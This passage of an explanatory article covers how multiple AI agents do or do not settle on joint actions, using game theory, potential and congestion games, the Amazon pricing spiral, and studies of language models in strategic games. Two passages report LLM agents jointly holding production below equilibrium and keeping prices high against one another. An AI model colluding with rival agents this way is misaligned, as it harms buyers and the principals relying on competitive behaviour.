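# Whether AI agents that respond to one another's stated preferences settle on a joint action

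## What it means for a group of agents to settle

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts towards a goal without a person approving every step. When several agents work in the same place, the right action for one often depends on what the others do, so each agent watches or asks the others and adjusts. The group has settled when this adjusting ends. The agents may instead keep cycling through the same choices, or none of them may make a move at all. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, has dealt with this problem since the mid-twentieth century. Distributed computing, the study of machines that work together without a central controller, approaches it as an engineering problem.

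AI agents now run into this problem in ordinary work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) covers agents that commit code to a shared repository, submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity, set prices against rival sellers and vote on group decisions. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) adds trading bots and schedulers that divide up shared computing resources. An agent that behaves sensibly on its own can still belong to a group that never settles, as a very small example shows.

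### Two agents and two slots

Two scheduling agents, each acting for a different person, must pick the same slot for a meeting, either the morning or the afternoon. Agent 1 does better with the morning and agent 2 with the afternoon, but both do better meeting at their worse time than not meeting at all. The table gives the payoffs, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 books morning | Agent 2 books afternoon |
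|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 books morning** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 books afternoon** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for an agent. Saying that agent 1 "wants" the morning means only that the morning has the higher payoff for that agent, not that the agent has feelings.

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story Luce and Raiffa told in 1957 about a couple choosing between a prize fight and a ballet. It is now a standard test for language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version with payoffs of ten and seven, and a second version that swaps which option favours which player, to control for any bias towards one label.

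A *joint action* is the combination of actions that all the agents take, one per agent. Here there are four: both morning, both afternoon, and the two mismatches. A *stated preference* is what an agent announces that it wants or intends. Agent 1 might truthfully announce "morning", or it might falsely claim that the afternoon is impossible when it is only second best. The table lists payoffs but not announcements, and an agent may have to act on the announcements without ever seeing the other's payoffs.

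A *response rule* turns what an agent has heard or seen from the others into its next statement or action. Two examples are "book whatever the other agent booked last" and "always book the morning", which ignores the other agent. The last thing to specify is the *schedule*, which determines whether agents update all at once, in turn, or at irregular times.

In *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015) build their model from the same parts under other names: a state, a reaction function for each agent, and a schedule. They point out that if the rules involve no chance, the starting history and the schedule determine everything that follows. Payoffs affect the outcome only through the response rules, so two groups with the same payoff table can reach different outcomes.

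Agent 1 starts by choosing the morning and agent 2 the afternoon, and each follows the rule of copying the other's last choice. If they update at the same moment, they swap choices, and the next update swaps them back. This is *oscillation*, in which the agents keep changing their actions and return to earlier joint actions without settling. As long as they update together, the oscillation continues and the meeting doesn't happen. The same thing can happen in messages before anyone books anything, if each agent adopts the other's stated preference.

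The agents can also follow the same rule but take turns. If agent 1 goes first, it switches to the afternoon to match agent 2, which then has nothing to change. They have settled after one move, on the slot agent 2 prefers. Had agent 2 gone first, they would have settled on the morning. The order of updating therefore determines both whether they meet and which agent gets the payoff of three.

Changing when agents act doesn't help if the fault is in the rule they follow. Suppose neither agent has booked, and each waits to match the other's *commitment*, a statement that an agent cannot take back or would lose something by taking back. Then neither books, even if they take turns, because each spends its turn waiting. This is *deadlock*, in which no agent makes a useful move because each is waiting for another or blocked by another, though all would gain from a change.

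*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language-model agents on the classic example of the blocking kind of deadlock. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork at once, no fork remains and nobody can eat. Unlike the two schedulers who sit waiting, every agent has acted, but the group is just as stuck.

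### Resting points

A *stable joint action* is one that no agent's response rule would change. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2009), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, similarly define a stable state as one that, "once reached, remains unchanged". When the rules involve no chance and depend only on the latest actions, the stable joint actions are exactly the fixed points of the rules, meaning the joint actions that the rules return unchanged. Under mutual copying, there are two stable joint actions, both agents choosing morning and both choosing afternoon. Each mismatch is unstable because it leads to the other mismatch.

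Other rules have other resting points, and a stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. If agent 1 always books the morning and agent 2 always books the afternoon, neither agent will ever change its action, so the mismatch is stable even though it yields no reward. If we count waiting as a third action, the deadlock above is also a resting point, because both agents wait and neither rule changes that.

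Stubbornness and waiting are arbitrary rules, and game theory has mostly studied a more purposeful one, in which each agent plays its *best response*, the action that serves it best given what the others are doing. If agent 2 has booked the afternoon, agent 1 gets two by joining it and zero by holding out for the morning, so joining is the best response. The same reasoning holds for either agent and either slot, so copying the other agent is always the best response in this game. The two agents that swapped slots endlessly were each playing a best response at every step, but to a booking the other was just giving up.

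A joint action is a *Nash equilibrium* when each agent's action is a best response to the others' actions. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, wrote that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a handier version that they call an announcement test: if all the players announced their strategies simultaneously, nobody would want to reconsider.

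Suppose both agents announce the morning. Agent 2 would prefer that both had announced the afternoon, but switching alone would lower its payoff from two to zero, so it stays with the morning and the outcome passes the test. Both announcing the afternoon also passes, because Agent 1 would prefer the morning but would get zero by switching alone. If the agents announce different slots, both want to change their announcements, so that outcome fails.

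When every response rule is a best response, the stable joint actions are the *pure* Nash equilibria, meaning those in which each agent takes a definite action. Otherwise they can differ. The two stubborn agents settle on a mismatch that is not an equilibrium, because either could give way and raise its payoff by two. Predicting what a group will do therefore requires knowing the rules the agents follow, because the payoff table gives only the equilibria and the agents may not be best-responding.

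An agent plays a *mixed strategy* when it chooses its action at random with fixed odds, like a poker player who randomly bluffs on some hands. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its average payoff by changing its own odds while the others keep theirs.

The two-slot game has one mixed equilibrium besides its two pure ones. Suppose agent 1 books the morning with probability *p*. Agent 2 then averages 2*p* from booking the morning and 3(1 − *p*) from booking the afternoon. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at *p* = 3/5. By symmetry, agent 2 books the afternoon with probability 3/5. They miss each other whenever both book their own favourite (probability 9/25) or both book the other's (4/25), so more than half of attempts fail. Each agent averages 6/5. The probabilities are stable, but the agents have not settled on a joint action, since the slots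 they book keep changing from one attempt to the next.

### Existence, reachability and quality

Whether a group of agents "will reach equilibrium" combines three questions: whether a stable joint action exists, whether the agents reach it from where they start, and whether it is a good outcome. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) separates at least some of these questions. It first addresses whether language-model agents would converge to an equilibrium, and then whether that equilibrium can be characterised.

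**Existence.** The two-slot game has two stable joint actions under best response, but a small change to the payoffs removes both. Suppose agent 1 gets one point when the slots match and agent 2 gets one point when they differ, perhaps because the person agent 2 represents is trying to avoid the other person. Agent 2 then switches slots whenever they match, and agent 1 switches whenever they differ. None of the four joint actions is stable, so the agents don't settle under any schedule.

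Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of best responses to it, then uses Kakutani's theorem to show that some combination belongs to its own set. In the chasing game, the equilibrium is for both agents to choose by tossing a fair coin. Nash's result therefore does not guarantee a stable joint action, and a designer who needs one has to check for it separately.

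**Reachability.** With the original payoffs, the agents have two stable joint actions, but if they start on a mismatch and always copy each other simultaneously, they keep swapping and reach neither. Jaggard and colleagues proved that whenever a game has two or more pure equilibria and each agent always has a single best response, best-responding agents can oscillate forever under some update schedule that never permanently stops any of them from updating. Other conditions can let them settle. If the two schedulers start on a match, they stay there, and if they start on a mismatch, a single step at which only one of them updates ends the swapping. A claim that a group will settle must therefore specify the response rules, the update schedule and the starting point. For some kinds of rule, there are tests that show whether the group will settle without running the agents.

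Mixed equilibria can also be hard to find. Nash's proof shows that one exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, showed that finding one, even approximately, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the known argument for its existence amounts to following a path that may be exponentially long. They believe that no fast general method exists, and they take this as evidence that in some games convergence would take too long to be practical. Their concern applies to large games, whereas the calculation above, for two agents and two slots, took a few lines.

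**Quality.** Both stable joint actions in the two-slot game give a total payoff of five, and they differ only in which agent gets three and which gets two. The payoffs favour neither agent. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent averages 6/5, less than the two it would get by always giving in. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) treats the mixed equilibrium as the reference point for agents that share no signal, because it assumes that they randomise independently. If both agents could see the same coin toss and use it to choose the slot, they would always meet and average 2.5 each.

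Many games have equilibria with different payoffs. Nash observed that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this is not necessarily true of other games. If a morning meeting in the two-slot game gave both agents three and an afternoon meeting gave both one, the afternoon would still be stable, because an agent that switched to the morning alone would get nothing.

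The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, and it is a bad one. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither confessed. Holt and Roth note that people in experiments often cooperate anyway, at least to some degree, which again shows that best response is an assumption about behaviour. They also describe a real case in which some American appellate judges tried to hire their law clerks just before competing judges did. Others responded, and the hiring date moved earlier until students were getting offers two years before the job began, based on their first-year grades. Judges and students had to decide far too early and with too little information, and a judge who returned to a later date alone would presumably have found the best candidates already hired.

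## Writing down the response rules and finding the resting points

An analyst who knows the agents' payoffs, and can assume that they play best responses, can often work out before running them whether they will settle. The analyst lists each agent's actions and writes down its best response to every combination of actions the others might take. The next step is to mark the joint actions in which every agent is playing its best response, since no agent would leave those. The analyst then checks whether agents that improve their positions one at a time must end up at one of them.

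The last step is the hard one, because a group can have a resting point and never reach it. Suppose the two scheduling agents can also book the evening. If both book daytime slots, agent 1 gets two points when the slots match and agent 2 gets two when they differ. If both book the evening, each gets three. If only one books the evening, it gets one and the other gets nothing. Bold type marks each agent's best response to the other's choice.

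| | Agent 2: morning | Agent 2: afternoon | Agent 2: evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: morning** | **2**, 0 | 0, **2** | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1: afternoon** | 0, **2** | **2**, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1: evening** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | **3**, **3** |

Only the cell where both book the evening has two bold numbers, so it is the only stable joint action. It is also the best outcome for both agents. But if both start with the morning and take turns playing best responses, they never reach the evening. Agent 2 switches to the afternoon, agent 1 follows, agent 2 goes back to the morning, and agent 1 follows again.

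The agents can leave this cycle if whichever one has zero moves to the evening for one point, since the other would then join it for three. An agent that picks at random among all its improving moves will eventually make this move, but one that always takes the largest gain never will. Game theorists call a game *weakly acyclic* if some sequence of single-agent improvements leads from every starting point to a pure equilibrium, even though other sequences may cycle. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* shows that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when a scheduler can, by forbidding certain moves, guarantee that the agents reach an equilibrium. Here, allowing only moves to the evening would be enough.

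### When improvement has to end

Monderer and Shapley, in *Potential Games* (1996), studied a class of games in which improving agents can't go round in circles, whatever order they move in. The idea is to find a single number for each joint action that tracks every agent's incentives at once. This is a *potential function*, and it rises whenever one agent improves its own position. The potential is *exact* if it changes by precisely the amount that the moving agent gains or loses:

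P(new joint action) − P(old joint action) = the mover's new payoff − the mover's old payoff.

The original two-slot game has an exact potential. We can assign the value zero to the mismatch in which agent 1 has the morning and agent 2 the afternoon. From there, either agent gains two by switching to the other's slot, so both matches have the value two. The other mismatch has the value −1, because either agent loses three by moving there from a match.

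In a game with finitely many joint actions, one-at-a-time improvement must end if the game has a potential. Every improvement raises the potential, so the group can't return to a joint action it has left and must eventually stop. It can stop only where no agent can improve alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium always exists in these games, since no agent can improve alone on a joint action with the highest potential.

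The argument depends on agents moving one at a time. When the two agents keep swapping slots simultaneously, the potential alternates between 0 and −1.

We can test whether an exact potential exists without guessing the function. Suppose two agents each have two actions to choose between, and everyone else's actions stay fixed. The first agent switches, then the second, then the first switches back, and then the second switches back. This returns the group to its starting joint action, so an exact potential would return to its starting value, and the movers' gains and losses would add up to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse: if the sum is zero around every such loop of four joint actions, an exact potential exists. Longer loops don't need to be checked separately because they break up into loops of four.

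Here is the loop for the two-slot game, starting from both agents in the morning.

| Move | Mover's payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 switches to the afternoon | 3 to 0 | −3 |
| Agent 2 switches to the afternoon | 0 to 3 | +3 |
| Agent 1 switches back to the morning | 2 to 0 | −2 |
| Agent 2 switches back to the morning | 0 to 2 | +2 |

The sum is zero, and this is the only loop to check in a game with two agents and two actions each. Larger games have more loops, but a computer can check a large number of them. A game with five agents and three actions each has 2,430 loops.

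In the chasing game, agent 1 gets a point for matching and agent 2 gets a point for differing. Game theorists call it *matching pennies*, after a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the faces match. If both agents start in the morning, agent 2 gains a point by switching to the afternoon, and agent 1 gains a point by following. Agent 2 then gains another point by switching back, and agent 1 gains another by following. The gains around this cycle sum to four rather than zero, so the game has no exact potential. Each switch also benefits the agent making it, so the agents will keep cycling as long as they keep making such switches.

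A nonzero sum doesn't prove that the agents will fail to settle. Suppose we record agent 1's payoffs in the two-slot game in cents and agent 2's in dollars. Agent 1's numbers become 100 times larger, and the loop now adds up to −300 + 3 − 200 + 2 = −495. The game fails the test, but every best response stays the same, so the agents settle as before. Settling doesn't require an exact potential. It is enough for the potential to rise by any amount whenever the mover gains, and a finite game has such a potential exactly when every sequence of improvements ends.

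If a game fails the loop test, the next step is to check for a circuit in which every move benefits the agent who makes it. This takes a diagram with an arrow from each joint action to every other that a single agent could reach by a change that raises its own payoff. If the arrows never form a circuit, the improvements must end. The check has to cover the whole diagram, because in games larger than two by two a circuit may have more than four steps. If there is a circuit, the agents may still be able to leave it, as they could in the game with the evening slot.

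### Queues, roads and other shared resources

Many practical problems already have a potential. In a *congestion game*, each agent chooses which resources to use, such as queues, servers or roads. The delay on each resource depends only on how many agents use it, and each agent wants to minimise its own total delay. In 1973, Rosenthal used an exact potential to prove that every such game has a pure Nash equilibrium.

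The potential is the sum, over all resources, of the delays that users would meet on arrival if each resource were filled one user at a time. If *d*(*k*) is the delay on a resource with *k* users, a resource with *n* users contributes *d*(1) + *d*(2) + … + *d*(*n*). This version falls when an agent switches to reduce its own delay, and putting a minus sign in front makes it rise instead.

Suppose five agents each submit one job to one of two queues. In the slow queue each job waits three minutes for every job there, including itself, and in the fast queue each waits two minutes per job. All five start in the slow queue.

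| | Slow queue | Fast queue | Mover's wait | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 jobs, 15 min each | empty | | 45 |
| First move | 4 jobs, 12 min each | 1 job, 2 min | 15 to 2 | 32 |
| Second move | 3 jobs, 9 min each | 2 jobs, 4 min each | 12 to 4 | 24 |
| Third move | 2 jobs, 6 min each | 3 jobs, 6 min each | 9 to 6 | 21 |

The potential drops by 13, then 8, then 3, and each drop equals the time the mover saves. A move removes the last term for the queue the job leaves, which equals its old delay, and adds a new last term for the queue it joins, which equals its new delay. After the third move, no job can shorten its wait by switching queues. Another job joining the fast queue would wait eight minutes, and one returning to the slow queue would wait nine.

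A resting point need not have the lowest total waiting time, though it happens to in this example. In another case, two agents choose between two queues. The first has a wait of two minutes for a lone job and four minutes each for two jobs, and the second always has a wait of five. Both agents end up in the first queue, for a total of eight minutes. Splitting up would reduce the total to seven, but the agent in the second queue could then cut its own wait from five to four by switching. The potential is six when they share the first queue and seven when they split up, so the agents are minimising the potential rather than the total wait.

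Monderer and Shapley showed that every congestion game has an exact potential and that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. The guarantee of a pure equilibrium depends on the agents being interchangeable. Milchtaich (1996) showed that a pure equilibrium may not exist when three or more agents add different amounts of congestion, suffer different delays from it, and choose among three or more resources. Agents whose payoffs also fall when other agents are delayed need a separate analysis.

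*Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (2026) uses the same idea to bound the time to settle in a routing problem. Each of *k* agents picks a path through a network and incurs a cost when it meets agents coming the other way along an edge. The total of these costs is a potential, and it can't exceed *w* × *k*² × *E*, where *w* is the largest weight on any edge and *E* is the number of edges. If the weights are whole numbers, each improvement lowers the total by at least one, so the agents can take at most that many steps. Ten agents on a network of 50 edges, with weights up to three, need at most 15,000 steps, though a real group may need far fewer.

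### Prices and other numbers

Agents that set prices, bids or quantities choose from a range of numbers too large to tabulate. The argument that improvement must end also doesn't apply to them, because it requires a finite number of joint actions. These agents can keep improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts, so whether they settle depends on whether their adjustments shrink.

Suppose agent 1 sets its number to *x* = *a* + *sy* whenever it sees agent 2's number *y*, and agent 2 sets *y* = *c* + *tx* whenever it sees *x*. The slopes *s* and *t* measure how strongly each agent reacts to the other. Putting agent 2's rule into agent 1's gives agent 1's number one round later:

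next *x* = (*a* + *sc*) + *st* × (current *x*).

The resting point is the value that this equation leaves unchanged, which is (*a* + *sc*) / (1 − *st*) as long as *st* is not 1. Subtracting it from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by *st*. So the agents settle from any starting point if *st*, the product of their slopes, is between −1 and 1. Otherwise they settle only if they start at the resting point. If *st* is above 1, the numbers move steadily away from the resting point. If *st* is negative, agent 1's number jumps from one side of the resting point to the other each round, and the swings shrink if *st* is above −1, stay the same size if it equals −1, and grow if it is below −1. For rules that are not straight lines, the same test applies to the slopes at the resting point, but only for agents that start close to it.

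In a Cournot game, a market in which firms choose how much to produce, the response rules have slopes that satisfy the condition. In one example from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, a firm producing *x* against a rival producing *y* earns 15*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*). Its best response is (15 − *y*)/2, which has a slope of −1/2. The rival has the same rule, so the product of the slopes is 1/4. If the first firm starts at 9 units, the second responds with 3, the first with 6, the second with 4.5 and the first with 5.25. The first firm's distance from the resting point of 5 units shrinks from 4 to 1 to 0.25.

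Two agents settle on a joint action under the same condition whether they take turns or move at the same time. With three or more agents, no single product determines whether they settle, and the result can depend on when each agent moves.

### The $23 million book

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon moved their prices further and further from the resting point. The biologist Michael Eisen watched this happen and published the figures in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). A researcher in his laboratory had gone to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

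Eisen checked the page repeatedly and worked out the rules from the prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a price high enough to cover the purchase.

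The slopes are the two multipliers, and their product is about 1.268. Neither rule has a constant term, so the only resting point is a price of zero, and the prices moved about 27% further from it each day. They doubled roughly every three days. On the second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that by 1.268 eight times gives $23.7 million, and the price did peak at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. At this rate, climbing to the peak from an ordinary price of $135 would have taken about 51 days.

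The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. A week later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while another seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

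A product below one would have stopped the climb, but if each seller had charged 0.9983 times the other's price, for a product of about 0.997, prices would have fallen slowly towards zero. A built-in sanity check on prices, which Eisen pointed out neither program had, would have worked better. With a ceiling of $200, for instance, prices would settle at $200 for bordeebook and $199.66 for profnath, a resting point that the multipliers alone did not have.

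### What the procedure leaves open

If there are several stable joint actions, finding them doesn't reveal which one the group will reach. In the two-slot game, that depended on who moved first. The outcome can be predicted more sharply when agents make mistakes. Suppose each agent usually plays its best response but sometimes picks another action, with worse actions less likely, and these mistakes slowly become rarer. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) draws on a standard result that such agents, playing a coordination game on a network, converge to the joint action with the highest potential.

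The match with the highest potential need not be the one with the highest payoffs. Suppose the afternoon gives an agent three points whatever the other does, while the morning gives four if both choose it and zero to an agent that chooses it alone. Both matches are stable, and the morning is better for both agents. But if a mismatch has potential zero, the morning match has potential one and the afternoon match has potential three, because those are the points an agent gains by switching to complete each match. The afternoon is the safer choice for an agent that doesn't know what the other will do. In the original two-slot game, both matches have a potential of two, so the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other.

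A potential also doesn't guarantee that the group settles soon. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions, and the basic argument shows only that the group never visits the same one twice. Some games, like the routing game, have a much better bound on the number of steps. But Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed in 2004 that some congestion games have starting points from which every sequence of improvements is exponentially long.

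The most serious problem with language models is that an agent may not follow the rule written down for it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents built on Google's Gemini Pro played best responses and converged on the Nash equilibrium when the prompt asked them to maximise the current round's payoff and ignore the future. But over repeated rounds of the production game above, a pair that started at the equilibrium of 5 units each had cut production to 3.75 by the fifth round, which raised each agent's payoff from 25 to about 28. As the last round approached, they drifted back towards best responses. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, their behaviour became unstable. The payoff formula was the same throughout, so a best-response table would have given the same prediction each time.

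Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found a similar gap with GPT-4 and related OpenAI models, in a market where best-responding firms would reach equilibrium within a few rounds. The models chose well against opponents that played fixed equilibrium strategies or best responses, but against one another they held production down and kept prices above the equilibrium level. A response rule based on a model's play against one kind of opponent may therefore be wrong for another. In markets with several firms, replacing only the few largest with programs that computed best responses brought prices back to the equilibrium.

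Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found models that didn't settle even in a game where settling should be trivial. In their version of a game called Harmony, a player scores five or three points for action A, depending on what the other player does, and one or zero for action B. A is the best response to either action, so the procedure predicts that both players choose A and stay there. But when the players exchanged no messages, both switched actions every round in 591 of 600 ten-round games between copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and in 498 of 600 between copies of Granite 3.3 8B. Most of these pairs switched together between both playing A and both playing B, which averages 2.5 points a round when five were available.

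Random play can't explain this, because an agent that chooses at random with fixed odds switches at most half the time on average. Copying can't either, since two copiers that start on the same action stay on it. Two other models, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B, switched much less, on roughly a third of rounds across all the games in the experiment. All four models are small, and Lorè and colleagues deliberately left out models trained for extended reasoning. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about assuming that agents play best responses, but it doesn't show how larger models behave.

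Asking a model what it expects the others to do, and then computing the best response to its answer, isn't a reliable way to work out its response rule. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-by-two games against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained a simple statistical model to read an estimate of those probabilities from each language model's internal activity. Playing the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the language model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's own choices closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play. The estimates that the models gave in words were mostly less accurate than the internal ones, and the models didn't make full use of those either. The models also tended to favour one action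 letter over the other regardless of the payoffs.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents eventually reach approximate Nash play if they update correctly on past play and their choices approach best responses over time. But the proof assumes a link between estimates and actions that Sobotka and colleagues found to be weak in the models they tested.

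A designer can deal with this by making the agents follow the written rule, either by computing the best response in ordinary code or by instructing the model to play it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* reports that most models can follow an explicit instruction to play the best response to a given payoff function, though this takes the strategic decision away from the model. Alternatively, the designer can leave the agents as they are, show each one every joint action many times, and fill in the table with its recorded responses instead of the best responses. For the Qwen pairs in Harmony, the table would be "after A, play B; after B, play A" for both players. This table has no resting point, so it correctly predicts that the pairs never settle.

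## Setting how much the agents care about one another

The two scheduling agents disagree about the slot because each counts only its own payoff. A designer can change this by including the other agent's payoff in the number each agent tries to maximise. The result is *deference*, a response rule in which an agent gives weight to what another agent wants and gives up some of what it would otherwise choose. Deference differs from copying or averaging the others' positions because those rules ignore how much anyone gains or loses.

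Language models may defer somewhat even before a designer asks them to. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, lists a 2024 comparison with 88,595 human players. In games about dividing or entrusting money, GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4-era model gave more weight to the other player than the humans did. Those models are old, so a designer would need to measure current ones.

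An agent can defer either to the other agent's own interests, meaning the payoffs in the table, or to the other's whole satisfaction, which may already include care for the first agent. The second kind of deference is circular and can fail in ways the first can't.

### Weighing the other agent's payoff

Suppose each agent puts weight *w* on the other's payoff and 1 − *w* on its own. Meeting in the morning is worth 3(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 3 − *w* to agent 1, and meeting in the afternoon is worth 2 + *w*. For agent 2, the two values are swapped. If they miss each other, both still get zero.

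| Weight on the other | Agent 1's values: morning, afternoon | Agent 2's values: morning, afternoon | Each agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | its own slot |
| 1/4 | 2.75, 2.25 | 2.25, 2.75 | its own slot |
| 1/2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | neither |
| 3/4 | 2.25, 2.75 | 2.75, 2.25 | the other's slot |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | the other's slot |

As each agent gives more weight to the other's preferences, the conflict shrinks until both are indifferent at a weight of one half. They then have no reason to pick one slot over the other, so they need a tie-breaking rule. Above one half, the conflict returns because each agent argues for the slot that suits the other.

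None of these weights changes the stable joint actions. Each agent always values a match at two or more and a mismatch at zero, so its best response is still to choose the other agent's slot. Two considerate agents that start on a mismatch and update at the same time will keep swapping slots, just as two selfish agents would.

Unequal weights can remove the conflict. If agent 1's weight is above one half and agent 2's is below it, both prefer the afternoon. For a single conflict like this one, making one agent deferential might therefore work better than making both very considerate.

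Unequal stakes also help the agents agree. Suppose that agent 1 gains *G* and agent 2 loses *L* if they meet in the morning instead of the afternoon. With a common weight *w*, agent 1 prefers the morning if (1 − *w*)*G* > *wL*, which means *w* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). Agent 2 prefers it if *wG* > (1 − *w*)*L*, which means *w* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If agent 1 gains three and agent 2 loses one, they agree on the morning at any weight between 1/4 and 3/4. In the two-slot game both stakes are one, so this range shrinks to the single point 1/2.

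A weight of one half lies inside the range whenever the stakes differ, because at that weight both agents maximise the same total. But this requires payoffs on a common scale. If agent 1 counts in cents and agent 2 in dollars, equal weights heavily favour agent 1, because its numbers are 100 times larger for the same amount of money. An agent that overstates its stake gets the same advantage.

### How much care is enough

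In the prisoner's dilemma, agents have to care enough about one another for a better outcome to be stable. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how much care is needed. It adds a fraction α of everyone's total payoff to each agent's own payoff, and looks for the smallest α that makes an outcome with the highest total a pure Nash equilibrium. For two agents, this is equivalent to each agent putting a weight *w* of α/(1 + 2α) on the other's payoff and 1 − *w* on its own.

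Suppose an agent that cooperates loses one point and gives the other agent three points. An agent that stops cooperating gains one point but lowers the total by two, so cooperation becomes stable at α = 1/2, or *w* = 1/4. If each cooperator gives three points to every other agent, the required α falls as the group grows, reaching 1/29 with eleven agents.

For other games, no finite α is enough. In the earlier Cournot game, for example, with profits of 15*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*), selfish firms settled at 5 units each, although both would have earned more at 3.75 each. If each firm puts weight *w* on the other's profit, its best response becomes 7.5 − *y*/(2(1 − *w*)). The firms then settle at 4.5 units each when *w* = 1/4, and at 3.75 only when *w* = 1/2, which no finite α can produce.

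The added care also makes each firm react more strongly to the other's output. The slope of the response rule is −1/2 for selfish firms, −2/3 at *w* = 1/4 and −1 at *w* = 1/2. The product of the two firms' slopes rises from 1/4 to 4/9 to 1, so at *w* = 1/2 it fails the test for pricing programs, which required a product below one. At this weight, which makes the best outcome stable, each firm tops up the other's output to 7.5 units. If the firms take turns, they settle after one move on whatever split results. If they update together, they stop converging at this weight. For example, if they start at 5 units each, both cut to 2.5, then return to 5, and keep alternating.

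*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) points out that care can even create a coordination problem that selfish agents don't have. Suppose two agents need the same test machine. If both use it at once, each gets one point. If only one uses it, that agent gets five points and the other gets none. If both wait, neither gets any. A selfish agent uses the machine whatever the other does, so two selfish agents settle immediately, for a total of two points. But an agent with a weight above 1/5 prefers to wait if the other is using the machine, and to use it if the other is waiting. Two such agents get a total of five points if one uses the machine while the other waits, but if they update at the same time, they can alternate between both using it and both waiting.

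The same essay also argues that moderate care can lower the total even when the agents have no trouble coordinating. In the following example, agent 1 decides whether to share a server, and agent 2 decides whether to run a small job or a large one. The large job slows agent 1 badly whether or not agent 1 shares.

| | Agent 2: small job | Agent 2: large job |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: keep the server** | 8, 4 | 1, 3 |
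| **Agent 1: share the server** | 7, 8 | 0, 11 |

Selfish agents settle on keeping the server and running the small job, for a total of 12. With a weight of 1/4, agent 1 shares, because sharing loses it one point and gains agent 2 at least four. Agent 2 then runs the large job, because at that weight its gain of three outweighs agent 1's loss of seven, and the total falls to 11. At a weight of 1/2, agent 2 runs the small job instead, and the total is 15. A designer who raises the weight gradually and sees the total fall could wrongly conclude that caring does harm in this game, when the weight is just too low.

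### Weighing the other agent's whole satisfaction

Now let *u* stand for an agent's payoff in the table and *U* for its whole satisfaction, which includes its care for the other agent. Agent 1 gives weight *a* to agent 2's satisfaction, and agent 2 gives weight *b* to agent 1's:

*U*₁ = *u*₁ + *aU*₂

*U*₂ = *u*₂ + *bU*₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives *U*₁ = *u*₁ + *au*₂ + *abU*₁, and therefore

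*U*₁ = (*u*₁ + *au*₂) / (1 − *ab*).

The division adds up a series in which agent 1 counts its own payoff, then *a* times agent 2's payoff, then *ab* times its own payoff again, because agent 2's satisfaction depends partly on agent 1's. With positive weights, the terms shrink only if *ab* is below one. This is the same slope test used for the pricing programs, with *a* and *b* as the slopes.

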